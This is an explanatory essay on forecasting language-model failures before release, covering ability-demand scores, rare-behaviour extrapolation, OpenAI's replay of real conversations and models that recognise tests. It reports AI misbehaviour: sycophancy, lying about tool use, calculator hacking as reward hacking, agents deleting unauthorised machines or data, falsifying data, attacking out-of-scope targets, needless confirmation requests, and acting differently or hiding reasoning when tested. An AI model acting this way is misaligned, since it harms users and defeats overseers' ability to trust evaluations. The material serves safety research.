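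The scores also explain why a benchmark's name can mislead. A small DeepSeek model got 90.5% on one mathematical reasoning test and 13.3% on another. Its quantitative reasoning ability was 4.5, and typical questions demanded about 2 on the first test but 4 or 5 on the second. MedCalcBench, a test of medical calculation, depends largely on finding the relevant details in a patient's notes. A hospital that chose a model by its MedCalcBench score could therefore misjudge how well the model calculates.

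### A medical question on three scales

A question about a 58-year-old man in Zhou and colleagues' supplement scores 5 for applied science (which includes medicine), 4 for natural science and 3 for logical reasoning. Suppose a model's abilities on these scales are 4, 4.5 and 4.5. A simple formula turns each pair of numbers into a chance of success:

chance = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ability − demand)))

The chances are 27% for applied science, 62% for natural science and 82% for logical reasoning. One way to combine them is the geometric mean, which here is the cube root of their product:

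(0.27 × 0.62 × 0.82)^(1/3) ≈ 0.52

The forecast, a geometric mean, is a 52% chance of a correct answer. If the model's ability in applied science were 2, its chance on that scale would be 5% and the forecast would fall to 29%. An ordinary average would fall only from 57% to 50%. The geometric mean is more realistic because good reasoning can't fully make up for missing medical knowledge.

The full formula uses all 18 scales and the score for guessing. It is easy to interpret, but the team's main predictor, a random forest, is more accurate and doesn't use the ability profile. A random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree checks a series of conditions, such as whether the demand for logical reasoning is above 3. The researchers trained a separate forest for each model, using the 19 scores for each question and whether the model had answered it correctly.

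A company could use such a forecast to send a question to another model or a person before the first model answers. In earlier work by some of the same researchers, a small model trained to predict a larger one's failures identified nearly half of them.

### When the tasks are unfamiliar

Zhou and colleagues tested the forecasts on 15 models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek, using questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. The models' own accuracy ranged from 10.2% for Babbage-002, an old OpenAI model, to 84.3% for o1.

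The researchers compared the forest with two other predictors that used the question's text. One was a small Llama model they fine-tuned to predict success. The other was a random forest that used the average of the question's word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent words).

They tested all three first on new questions from familiar tasks, then on whole tasks withheld from the training data, and finally on whole benchmarks withheld from it. The table gives the AUROC, the measure used for coding agents, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The number in brackets is the calibration error, the average gap between the predicted chance of success and the actual success rate. The averages, from the 2025 preprint by Zhou and colleagues, give more weight to the more accurate models.

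| Questions | Demand scores | Fine-tuned Llama | Word embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 0.839 (0.011) | 0.840 (0.043) | 0.805 (0.032) |
| Unseen tasks | 0.810 (0.022) | 0.788 (0.075) | 0.740 (0.047) |
| Unseen benchmarks | 0.747 (0.037) | 0.692 (0.121) | 0.480 (0.114) |

On familiar tasks, the fine-tuned Llama distinguished successes from failures as well as the demand scores did, but the demand scores did better when the tasks changed. Between the first row and the last, the demand scores lost about 27% of their lead over chance, while Llama lost about 44% and the word embeddings lost all of theirs.

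Of these tests, the unseen benchmark is the closest to a new domain. Its AUROC of 0.747 means the predictor would rank a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure about three times in four. That would help someone decide which answers to check first, but the predictor would miss too many failures to replace checking.

Predictions worsened more for models trained to reason. For GPT-4o, the AUROC fell from 0.882 on familiar tasks to 0.826 on unseen benchmarks, but for o1 it fell from 0.853 to 0.710. Leading models now resemble o1 more than GPT-4o, so the average probably overstates how well the method works on them. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the drop was larger for reasoning models because the battery had too few very hard questions. The best models often succeeded even at level 5, so the predictor had few failures to learn from.

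Calibration held up better on unseen benchmarks, where the chances of success predicted from demand scores differed from actual success rates by less than four percentage points on average. A hospital could therefore score a sample of its own questions and average the predictions to estimate a model's error rate. But the team tested only benchmark questions, so the estimate might be less accurate for questions that staff and patients ask.

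Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, reports that forecasts of how models such as GPT-4o will do on new tasks are about 88% accurate. The figure probably comes from the forecasts' AUROC of 0.882 for GPT-4o, which is for familiar tasks and isn't the percentage of forecasts that were right. An accuracy percentage can also sound more impressive than it is, because GPT-4o answered 71.3% of the questions correctly and a forecaster who always predicted success would have been right just as often.

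Some of the predictability comes from how people write tests. A predictor that used only the scores for unusualness, length and guessing reached 0.742 on familiar tasks and 0.644 on unseen benchmarks. Few questions in real use come with four possible answers, so information about test format would be less helpful there. A predictor without those three scores still reached 0.731 on unseen benchmarks, so most of the value of the knowledge and ability scores doesn't depend on test format.

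### Failures outside the forecast

ADeLe works only for questions with answers that software can check. The team excluded tasks with several valid answers. It then removed 27% of the 21,996 questions it had collected, mostly because GPT-4o rated them as flawed or two AI graders didn't clearly agree on whether an answer was right. These exclusions made the measurements cleaner, but real users ask many ambiguous questions, and it is probably harder to predict whether a model will answer those correctly.

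GPT-4o scored the demands, helped to grade the answers and was one of the 15 models tested, so its weaknesses could have affected more than one step. The researchers checked part of this by having DeepSeek-V3 score the demands instead, and the forecasts were about as good. They were moderately worse when a much smaller Llama model did the scoring.

A bigger limitation for safety is that ADeLe forecasts what a model can do, while many failures depend on what it tends to do. The agent that deleted PocketOS's data could presumably have stopped and asked for help. A model that writes insecure code after fine-tuning may still be able to write secure code. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by one of ADeLe's co-authors, describes measuring such tendencies, or propensities, as a future extension.

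The forecasts also assume that the model receives the whole question, but participants in the Oxford trial often left out symptoms. The forecasts give every attempt at a question the same chance of success. *Beyond accuracy*, a 2026 study of twelve models on a medical assessment task, found that several performed excellently in one run and failed outright in another. Two wordings of the same question will usually get the same demand scores, so ADeLe can't predict the failure Cummings described, in which a user reorders the words and gets a different reply.

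Other researchers have started to use the scales. *Scales++* (2025) uses 16 of them to choose small sets of test questions, so that models can be evaluated with less computation. This is evidence that the scores are useful, but it doesn't independently test whether they predict failures in a new domain.

### Sudden jumps in ability

A predictor trained on one model's answers can't predict what the next model will be able to do. A well-known example is the jump in GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition, which Ganguli and colleagues reported.

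In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called abilities like this "emergent", meaning that larger models have them, smaller ones don't, and nobody can predict them by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. If a sum counts as right only when every digit is right, steady improvement on single digits can look like a sudden leap.

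GPT-3's results show how this could happen. If every answer has three digits and the model's errors on them are independent, the chance of a correct sum is the cube of the chance of a correct digit. The reported accuracies of under 1%, 8% and 80% would then imply single-digit accuracies of below 22% in the smallest versions, 43% at 13 billion parameters and 93% at 175 billion. That is still a large improvement, but a forecaster who had tracked single-digit accuracy would have had some warning of the jump to 80%.

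The choice of score affects whether the jump was predictable, but the jump still matters, since someone who needs a sum can't use an answer with only two of its three digits right. Schaeffer and colleagues' argument works best for tasks that researchers can divide into small steps. It is less clear what to track before a model can, say, find a flaw in a legal argument.

The dispute hasn't been fully settled, but size is no longer the only important difference between models. Zhou and colleagues found that in the Llama and DeepSeek families, the largest model was only slightly better than the second largest on nearly every scale. Training models to reason made a clearer difference. It improved logical and quantitative reasoning and the ability to work out what other people believe, even in a model with 7 billion parameters. A forecast based on size alone would have missed this. Zhou and colleagues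 add that their reasoning scales might have revealed little about the models common before 2024, so forecasters also have to choose what to measure before they know which measurements will be useful.

### Models that fail together

If different models fail on the same questions, a user who knows one model's weaknesses can predict some of another's, but asking a second model to check the first gives less protection. Earlier studies found that models from different companies choose the same wrong answer more often than their error rates would suggest. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested whether they could predict which models would share wrong answers in this way.

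They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how alike the models' writing was by compressing it, as a computer does when it makes a zip file. If two texts share patterns, they take up less space when compressed together. The measure is

distance = (C(xy) − smaller of C(x) and C(y)) / larger of C(x) and C(y)

where C(x) and C(y) are the compressed sizes of the two texts and C(xy) is their compressed size together. If the texts take up 100 and 120 bytes separately and 150 together, the distance is (150 − 100)/120, or about 0.42. If they share no patterns, they take up 220 bytes together and the distance is 1. Tieman and Markou repeated the calculation with the characters scrambled, which allowed them to remove the effects of length and of how often each character appeared.

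They then compared the models' wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. On all ten, pairs of models whose writing was less alike tended to share fewer wrong answers, even after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy and for similarity of meaning. The average correlation was −0.216, which accounts for only about 5% of the remaining variation. After they controlled for the compression measure, differences in meaning didn't predict fewer shared errors.

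The measure was more useful for choosing a group of models. When five models chosen because they wrote differently from one another voted on each answer, the majority gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than in other groups of similar accuracy. A company could choose its models this way without first collecting questions and correct answers from its own field.

Tieman and Markou tested questions with fixed answers and left agents to future work. They mention a 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in which hundreds of agents coordinated on harmful activity that no operator had approved, and few refused. This is one case, but it suggests that shared failures also occur outside tests with fixed answers.

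The medical genetics study found the same overlap. Models from different families gave identical wrong answers to the hardest questions, possibly because they had learned from some of the same texts. A clinic that uses one model to check another would therefore get the least protection on the questions where it most needs a second opinion. It could still use the overlap by testing each new model first on the questions that earlier models got wrong.

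## Forecasting how often a released model will misbehave

ADeLe forecasts whether a model can answer a question. A developer about to release a model to millions of people also needs to know how often it will do things it shouldn't, such as lying about its work or flattering users. OpenAI misjudged this frequency in April 2025 for a kind of failure it already knew about.

### The update that passed its tests

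On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic, or overly agreeable. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

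Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests, including those of behaviour, generally looked good, and the small number of users given the new version in a trial seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who talk to each model before release felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but their concerns were more about tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

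The user trial was a poor way to detect this failure because people often like being agreed with, and that preference had probably helped to cause it. The update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check, although each had looked beneficial when tested separately.

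OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the company's published rules for its models discourage it. They had predicted the kind of failure but had no forecast of its rate, because no test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI promised to add such a test and to let behaviour problems block a release even when user trials look good.

Even with a test for each known failure, developers can miss failures that are too rare to show up in the tests or that nobody thought to test for.

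### Failures too rare to appear in a test

A test of 1,000 queries will probably miss a failure that happens once in 100,000 queries, but a chatbot that answers a billion queries would produce it about 10,000 times. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to forecast such failures from a small test. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic.

The method relies on a model's ability to answer the same query differently each time. A query might get a harmless answer 9,999 times and then a harmful one. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a query produces the bad output its elicitation probability, p. A tester who sees no bad outputs can still estimate p for each query and find the query most likely to produce one.

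The highest p tends to rise as the tester tries more queries, just as the tallest person in a crowd tends to be taller in a bigger crowd. Jones and colleagues found that it often rises in a regular way, with −log p falling as a power of the number of queries:

−ln(highest p among n queries) ≈ c × n^(−k)

The constants c and k come from the test data. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p by the same fraction.

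Suppose the highest p is 1 in a million among 100 queries and 1 in 10,000 among 1,000 queries. Then −ln p has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. It should fall by another third with each tenfold increase in queries, to 6.1 among 10,000 and 4.1 among 100,000. Since e^(−4.1) is about 0.017, the worst of 100,000 queries should produce the bad output about 1.7% of the time. Someone who sent that query 41 times would have about an even chance of getting the bad output, even though the tester may never have seen it.

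The researchers fit the curve to the ten highest values in the test. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima and minima, gives reasons to expect this pattern in many cases but doesn't guarantee it.

To check the forecasts, the researchers had a model write large numbers of queries asking for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They then measured how likely several Claude models were to reply to each query with a particular harmful sentence. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000 queries, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% of the forecasts were that close.

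A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1.7% could mean a true rate anywhere from 0.17% to 17%. Some errors were much larger, and the average across all settings, measured on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50. Many of the probabilities were so small that even an error of this size made little practical difference. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is. The method underestimated the risk only 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

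A harmful answer can take many forms, so the probability of one sentence understates the risk. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a telling keyword. They correctly forecast whether the highest probability of such an answer would exceed 50% in three-quarters of cases. They also forecast how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions under different standing instructions. Those forecasts of the highest probability were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the simpler method.

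Many small risks can also add up to a large one. The chance of at least one bad output is

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

A query with a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer would look safe in a test, but 100,000 such queries have a 63% chance of producing at least one harmful answer.

All these forecasts assume that the test queries and the real ones come from the same source. Jones and colleagues studied changes in the number of queries, not in what people ask. They suggest building the test from past use or a small trial, but attackers may change tactics and other users may find new tasks for a model. A company moving into a new domain can't assume that its old queries resemble the new ones. The largest jump in the experiments was about a thousandfold, so the method is also unproven at the scale of a popular chatbot, which answers billions of queries.

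Later research makes the calculation more practical. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) precisely estimates individual rare events, which could improve the data used in such a forecast. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used 30% of a set of 7,725 queries to reliably forecast the worst risks in the other 70%. But the set consisted of 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests, so the two parts were probably more alike than a test and real use would be. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) fine-tunes the agent itself so that its worst failures are easier to predict from a small set of tasks.

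### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has tried to forecast more common misbehaviour by replaying old conversations with a new model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) call this deployment simulation in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They take a random sample of recent conversations, remove identifying information, and cut each conversation off after a user message. The new model then writes the next reply. Real people wrote the user messages, whereas in the medical studies a model had to invent what the simulated patients said.

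An automated audit searches the new replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. For each known kind, another model follows written instructions to count how often it occurs, and that rate becomes the forecast. The team freezes the forecasts and the grading instructions before the release. After the release, it applies the same instructions to real conversations with the new model and compares the results with the forecasts.

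Williams and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with four models in the GPT-5 series. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, including hate speech, help with violent crime, invented facts and false claims about using tools.

They compared the simulation with two baselines. One was OpenAI's existing set of challenging prompts, taken from conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. The other was the assumption that each rate would be the same as the previous model's.

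The simulation did best at predicting whether misbehaviour would become more or less common. Over three releases, there were 13 cases in which a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and the challenging prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the challenging prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where their score stayed at zero and so gave no direction. Across all 20 categories, including those that the challenging prompts don't cover, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of such changes.

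The team made forecasts before seeing the results for only four of the 13 comparisons, all involving GPT-5.4. Its simulation-based forecasts were correct in all four. The team applied the method to the earlier releases retrospectively.

According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, across 60 combinations of category and release. This correlation overstates the forecasts' skill, because common kinds of misbehaviour tend to stay common and rare ones rare. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for simply assuming that rates would not change.

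The table shows eight of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4. All rates are per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | Previous model's rate | Forecast | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate speech | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
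| Inventing facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools was successful. The rate more than tripled, which a forecast of no change would have missed. But the rate of encouraging emotional reliance, a failure related to the sycophancy of 2025, rose to two and a half times its old level, while the simulation forecast a slight fall.

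### No better than assuming no change

The team had registered in advance the hypothesis that its forecasts would beat the assumption of unchanged rates, and the results didn't support it. The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. For each category, the score was

score = −[r × ln(p) + (1 − r) × ln(1 − p)]

where p is the forecast rate and r is the actual one. A lower score is better. This score gives most weight to errors on common kinds of misbehaviour, so a few categories largely decided the result. Without the invented facts, the simulation would have come out ahead. Without its success on lying about tools, it would have been much further behind.

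When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation's forecast was closer to the new rate than the old rate was in 8 of 11 categories. When the change was smaller, the forecast was closer in only 3 of 9. Williams and colleagues attribute this to constant biases in the simulation, which matter most when the real change is small.

This is a point in the method's favour, because developers care most about large changes. But before a release, a developer has only the forecasts and doesn't know which rates will actually change a lot. In eight categories, the forecast for GPT-5.4 differed from the old rate by a factor of at least 1.5, and the actual rate moved in the forecast direction in only five.

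Comparing two simulations works better than comparing a simulation with real use, because some of the biases cancel out. The team used this approach to predict whether rates would rise or fall. For hate speech, the simulated rate rose from 14.3 per 100,000 for the previous model to 25.1 for GPT-5.4. The actual rate rose from 17.8 to 39.0, so the simulation was right about the direction but too low for both models. A developer can therefore have more confidence in a forecast that hate speech will increase than in a forecast of its exact rate.

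Some of the forecasts were also made after the release. The team registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. It then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before it first looked at the results. The new forecasts came too late to inform the decision to release the model, and the original ones didn't beat the assumption of unchanged rates either. The team later corrected two errors in its analysis, and both corrections made the simulation look worse.

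### Calculator hacking

The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic but acts as though it had searched for information. The behavior first appeared in GPT-5.1. OpenAI classifies it as reward hacking, which means getting a high score in training in a way the developers didn't intend.

Calculator hacking is the only significant new kind of misalignment that Williams and colleagues know of in ChatGPT during the period they studied. They found it when they audited a simulated release of GPT-5.1, so OpenAI could have discovered the behaviour before the public did, without anyone having thought of it first. This directly answers Cummings's doubts about foreseeing new failure modes, but the evidence is thin because the team already knew about the behaviour when it ran the audit, and calculator hacking was fairly common in GPT-5.1, which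 made it easier to find.

For GPT-5.4, the team predicted that no new kind of misalignment would occur more than about 3 times in 100,000 replies. An audit of about 700,000 real conversations found none. This conclusion depends on the audit detecting any new behaviour that occurred at least ten times in the sample, and finding one common behaviour in GPT-5.1 isn't enough to show that it would.

Predicting the rate was much harder. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The previous model's rate of 11.0 would have been a better forecast.

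To find the cause of the forecast errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. A perfect simulation would have matched the rates in real use, so any difference had to come from the simulation or from chance, not from a change in what users asked. Most of the largest errors came from this difference. The researchers estimate that with a perfect simulation, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main problem was running the replays through different software from the real service, and they have since fixed this.

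If they are right, later forecasts should be better, but OpenAI has had trouble checking this. It changed the simulation so much after forecasting GPT-5.5's behaviour that it couldn't compare those forecasts fairly with the results. In the system card (safety report) for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI forecast about 30% fewer false claims of having completed work and found no calculator hacking in the simulation. The earlier simulation had missed most of GPT-5.4's calculator hacking, so the new result is reassuring only if the new simulation reproduces the browser tool more faithfully. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5's existing use, the typical error was still a factor of 1.5.

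Even a perfect simulation would have to forecast rates that change over time. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a given misbehaviour often varied more from week to week within one release than from one release to the next. Some of this variation may come from OpenAI changing a model's standing instructions after release. The researchers think they could reduce the forecasting error by replaying only the most recent conversations.

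### What old conversations leave out

A replay puts a new model into old situations. If a release comes with a new tool, or people start using the model for something different, the old conversations contain no examples of what could go wrong there. For example, in its account of the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI wrote that people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it hadn't seen as much even a year earlier. Conversations from 2024 would therefore have contained fewer of the situations where flattery does the most harm.

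The simulation also stops after one reply, so it can't show how a user's behaviour changes over weeks of talking to a flattering chatbot. Simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts in early experiments, but those forecasts were of overall rates of misbehaviour, not of its effects on people.

The sample also excludes business accounts, conversations with attached files, and products that other companies build on OpenAI's models. A hospital that builds its own chatbot would get a forecast based largely on how other people use ChatGPT, so the forecast would be subject to distribution shift. The hospital could replay its own records once it had some, but a company entering a new domain has none at the start, when a forecast would be most useful.

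Rare failures are also hard to measure. OpenAI says its experiments can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A disaster that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about severe behaviour, which is rare and lies in the tails of the distribution. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations that are likely to cause trouble, then correcting for the biased sample. That would help with rare failures in familiar uses, but it wouldn't reveal failures that depend on a new tool.

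*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) provides some evidence on how quickly old conversations lose their value. Sheahan and Carroll used newer OpenAI models to replay about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's creators had given people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for permission to publish their chats.

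Williams and colleagues found that forecasts from WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Although the WildChat conversations were two or three years old, they could still reveal a new model's faults. They reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a similar rate to real use, even though the models in the original chats had never done it.

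This matters for outside researchers, who can't see OpenAI's private data and usually can't see a model's full written reasoning. Hiding that reasoning from the grader raised the average error on misalignment from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank models from four companies. For the 11 models that appeared in both, their ranking closely matched one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models with invented scenarios. The grader was an OpenAI model, so it may have favoured other OpenAI models.

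WildChat is much less useful for forecasting how agents will behave. About two-thirds of the conversations in the sample had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting. The Sheahan and Carroll forecasts had errors about 37 times as large for the six categories most closely connected to agents as for the others. Old chats can apparently substitute for new chats in a forecast, but not for long tasks that use many tools.

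### Simulating an agent's tools

A coding agent's next step depends on files, websites and the results of earlier commands, which may have changed since the original conversation. Giving an unreleased model access to the real systems would risk the harm the forecast is meant to prevent, such as another deleted database. OpenAI therefore has a second model imitate the tools' responses.

Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's staff had assigned to its coding agent, Codex. They gave the imitating model the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, examples of earlier tool responses, and read-only access to some online services. Another model acted as judge, trying to pick the real run when shown a real and a simulated one. Without the extra information, the simulated run passed as the real one 11.6% of the time. With all of it, the simulated run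 passed 49.5% of the time, almost the 50% expected if the judge couldn't tell them apart.

In a later test of the method, simulations suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously harmful actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw increases of similar size when its staff used the model. In one case, a user authorised the agent to delete three virtual machines. When it couldn't find them, it chose three others without asking and may have destroyed unsaved work. The simulations predicted roughly how much more common this general kind of failure would become, but not which user would lose work. Some of the replayed conversations came from staff who were already using a nearly finished version of GPT-5.6 Sol, an advantage that a developer entering a new domain would lack.

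In September 2026 OpenAI used the same approach for a larger model, simulating 54,218 internal coding tasks with both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). An automated monitor flagged seriously harmful behaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's, a drop of 53%, but Astra searched for login credentials more often. OpenAI treats these results as evidence about its own staff's use of the model and warns that outside customers may use it differently.

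### Models that recognise tests

A model that recognises a test may behave differently during it, which would make any forecast based on the test unreliable. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. The model might behave better because it expects someone to check its work, or worse because it thinks nothing real is at stake, as Anthropic's models did when they broke into real systems during exercises. OpenAI reported in 2026 that evaluation awareness had influenced the results of some alignment tests.

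Ordinary tests are easy to recognise. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 records of its own behaviour and asked it to classify them as tests or real use. It identified at least 98.9% of the runs from each group of ordinary tests, often from simple clues such as an exam-style question or a request for a file named solution.py. It also labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests. Many of the real conversations it mislabelled came from people who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

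A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested while it works, so the researchers also searched the model's written reasoning. The model discussed how someone might grade or monitor it in 62% to 76% of runs in the alignment tests, but in only 0.12% of real conversations. The rate in replayed conversations was again close to the rate in real ones. This similarity is probably the strongest argument for replays over ordinary tests, since it applies even to kinds of misbehaviour that developers already know how to measure.

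The advantage was smaller for GPT-6 Astra's simulated coding tasks. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original work, which several models had done. OpenAI repeated its comparison using only tasks where neither model had shown this awareness, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. That makes it less likely that Astra did better only because it suspected a test, but the check can't detect suspicions that a model doesn't write down.

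A model can suspect that it is being tested during real use as well as in an unrealistic simulation. A commenter on the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* pointed out that this can happen after a tool error, or when someone has edited a file since the model last read it. A developer who removed every such problem from a simulation would make it less realistic.

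A drop in how often a model mentions being tested is also hard to interpret. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so far less often than GPT-5.5. It may have detected fewer tests, or detected them without mentioning it. Forecasts of deception have the same problem, because OpenAI's graders look for signs of deception in the model's written reasoning. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than earlier models to include incriminating information there.

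Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, had this problem when it tested Astra. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But in 41.1% of samples across Apollo's tests at a high reasoning setting, Astra mentioned that it might be in a test, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about how well aligned Astra was.

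The UK AI Security Institute found that a small change in a test could affect how often a model misbehaved as much as a change of model could. It gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled out using it. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, and the institute couldn't tell how much this affected its actions. A forecast for real use would need to account for that suspicion and for how often people's instructions would rule out using the internet.
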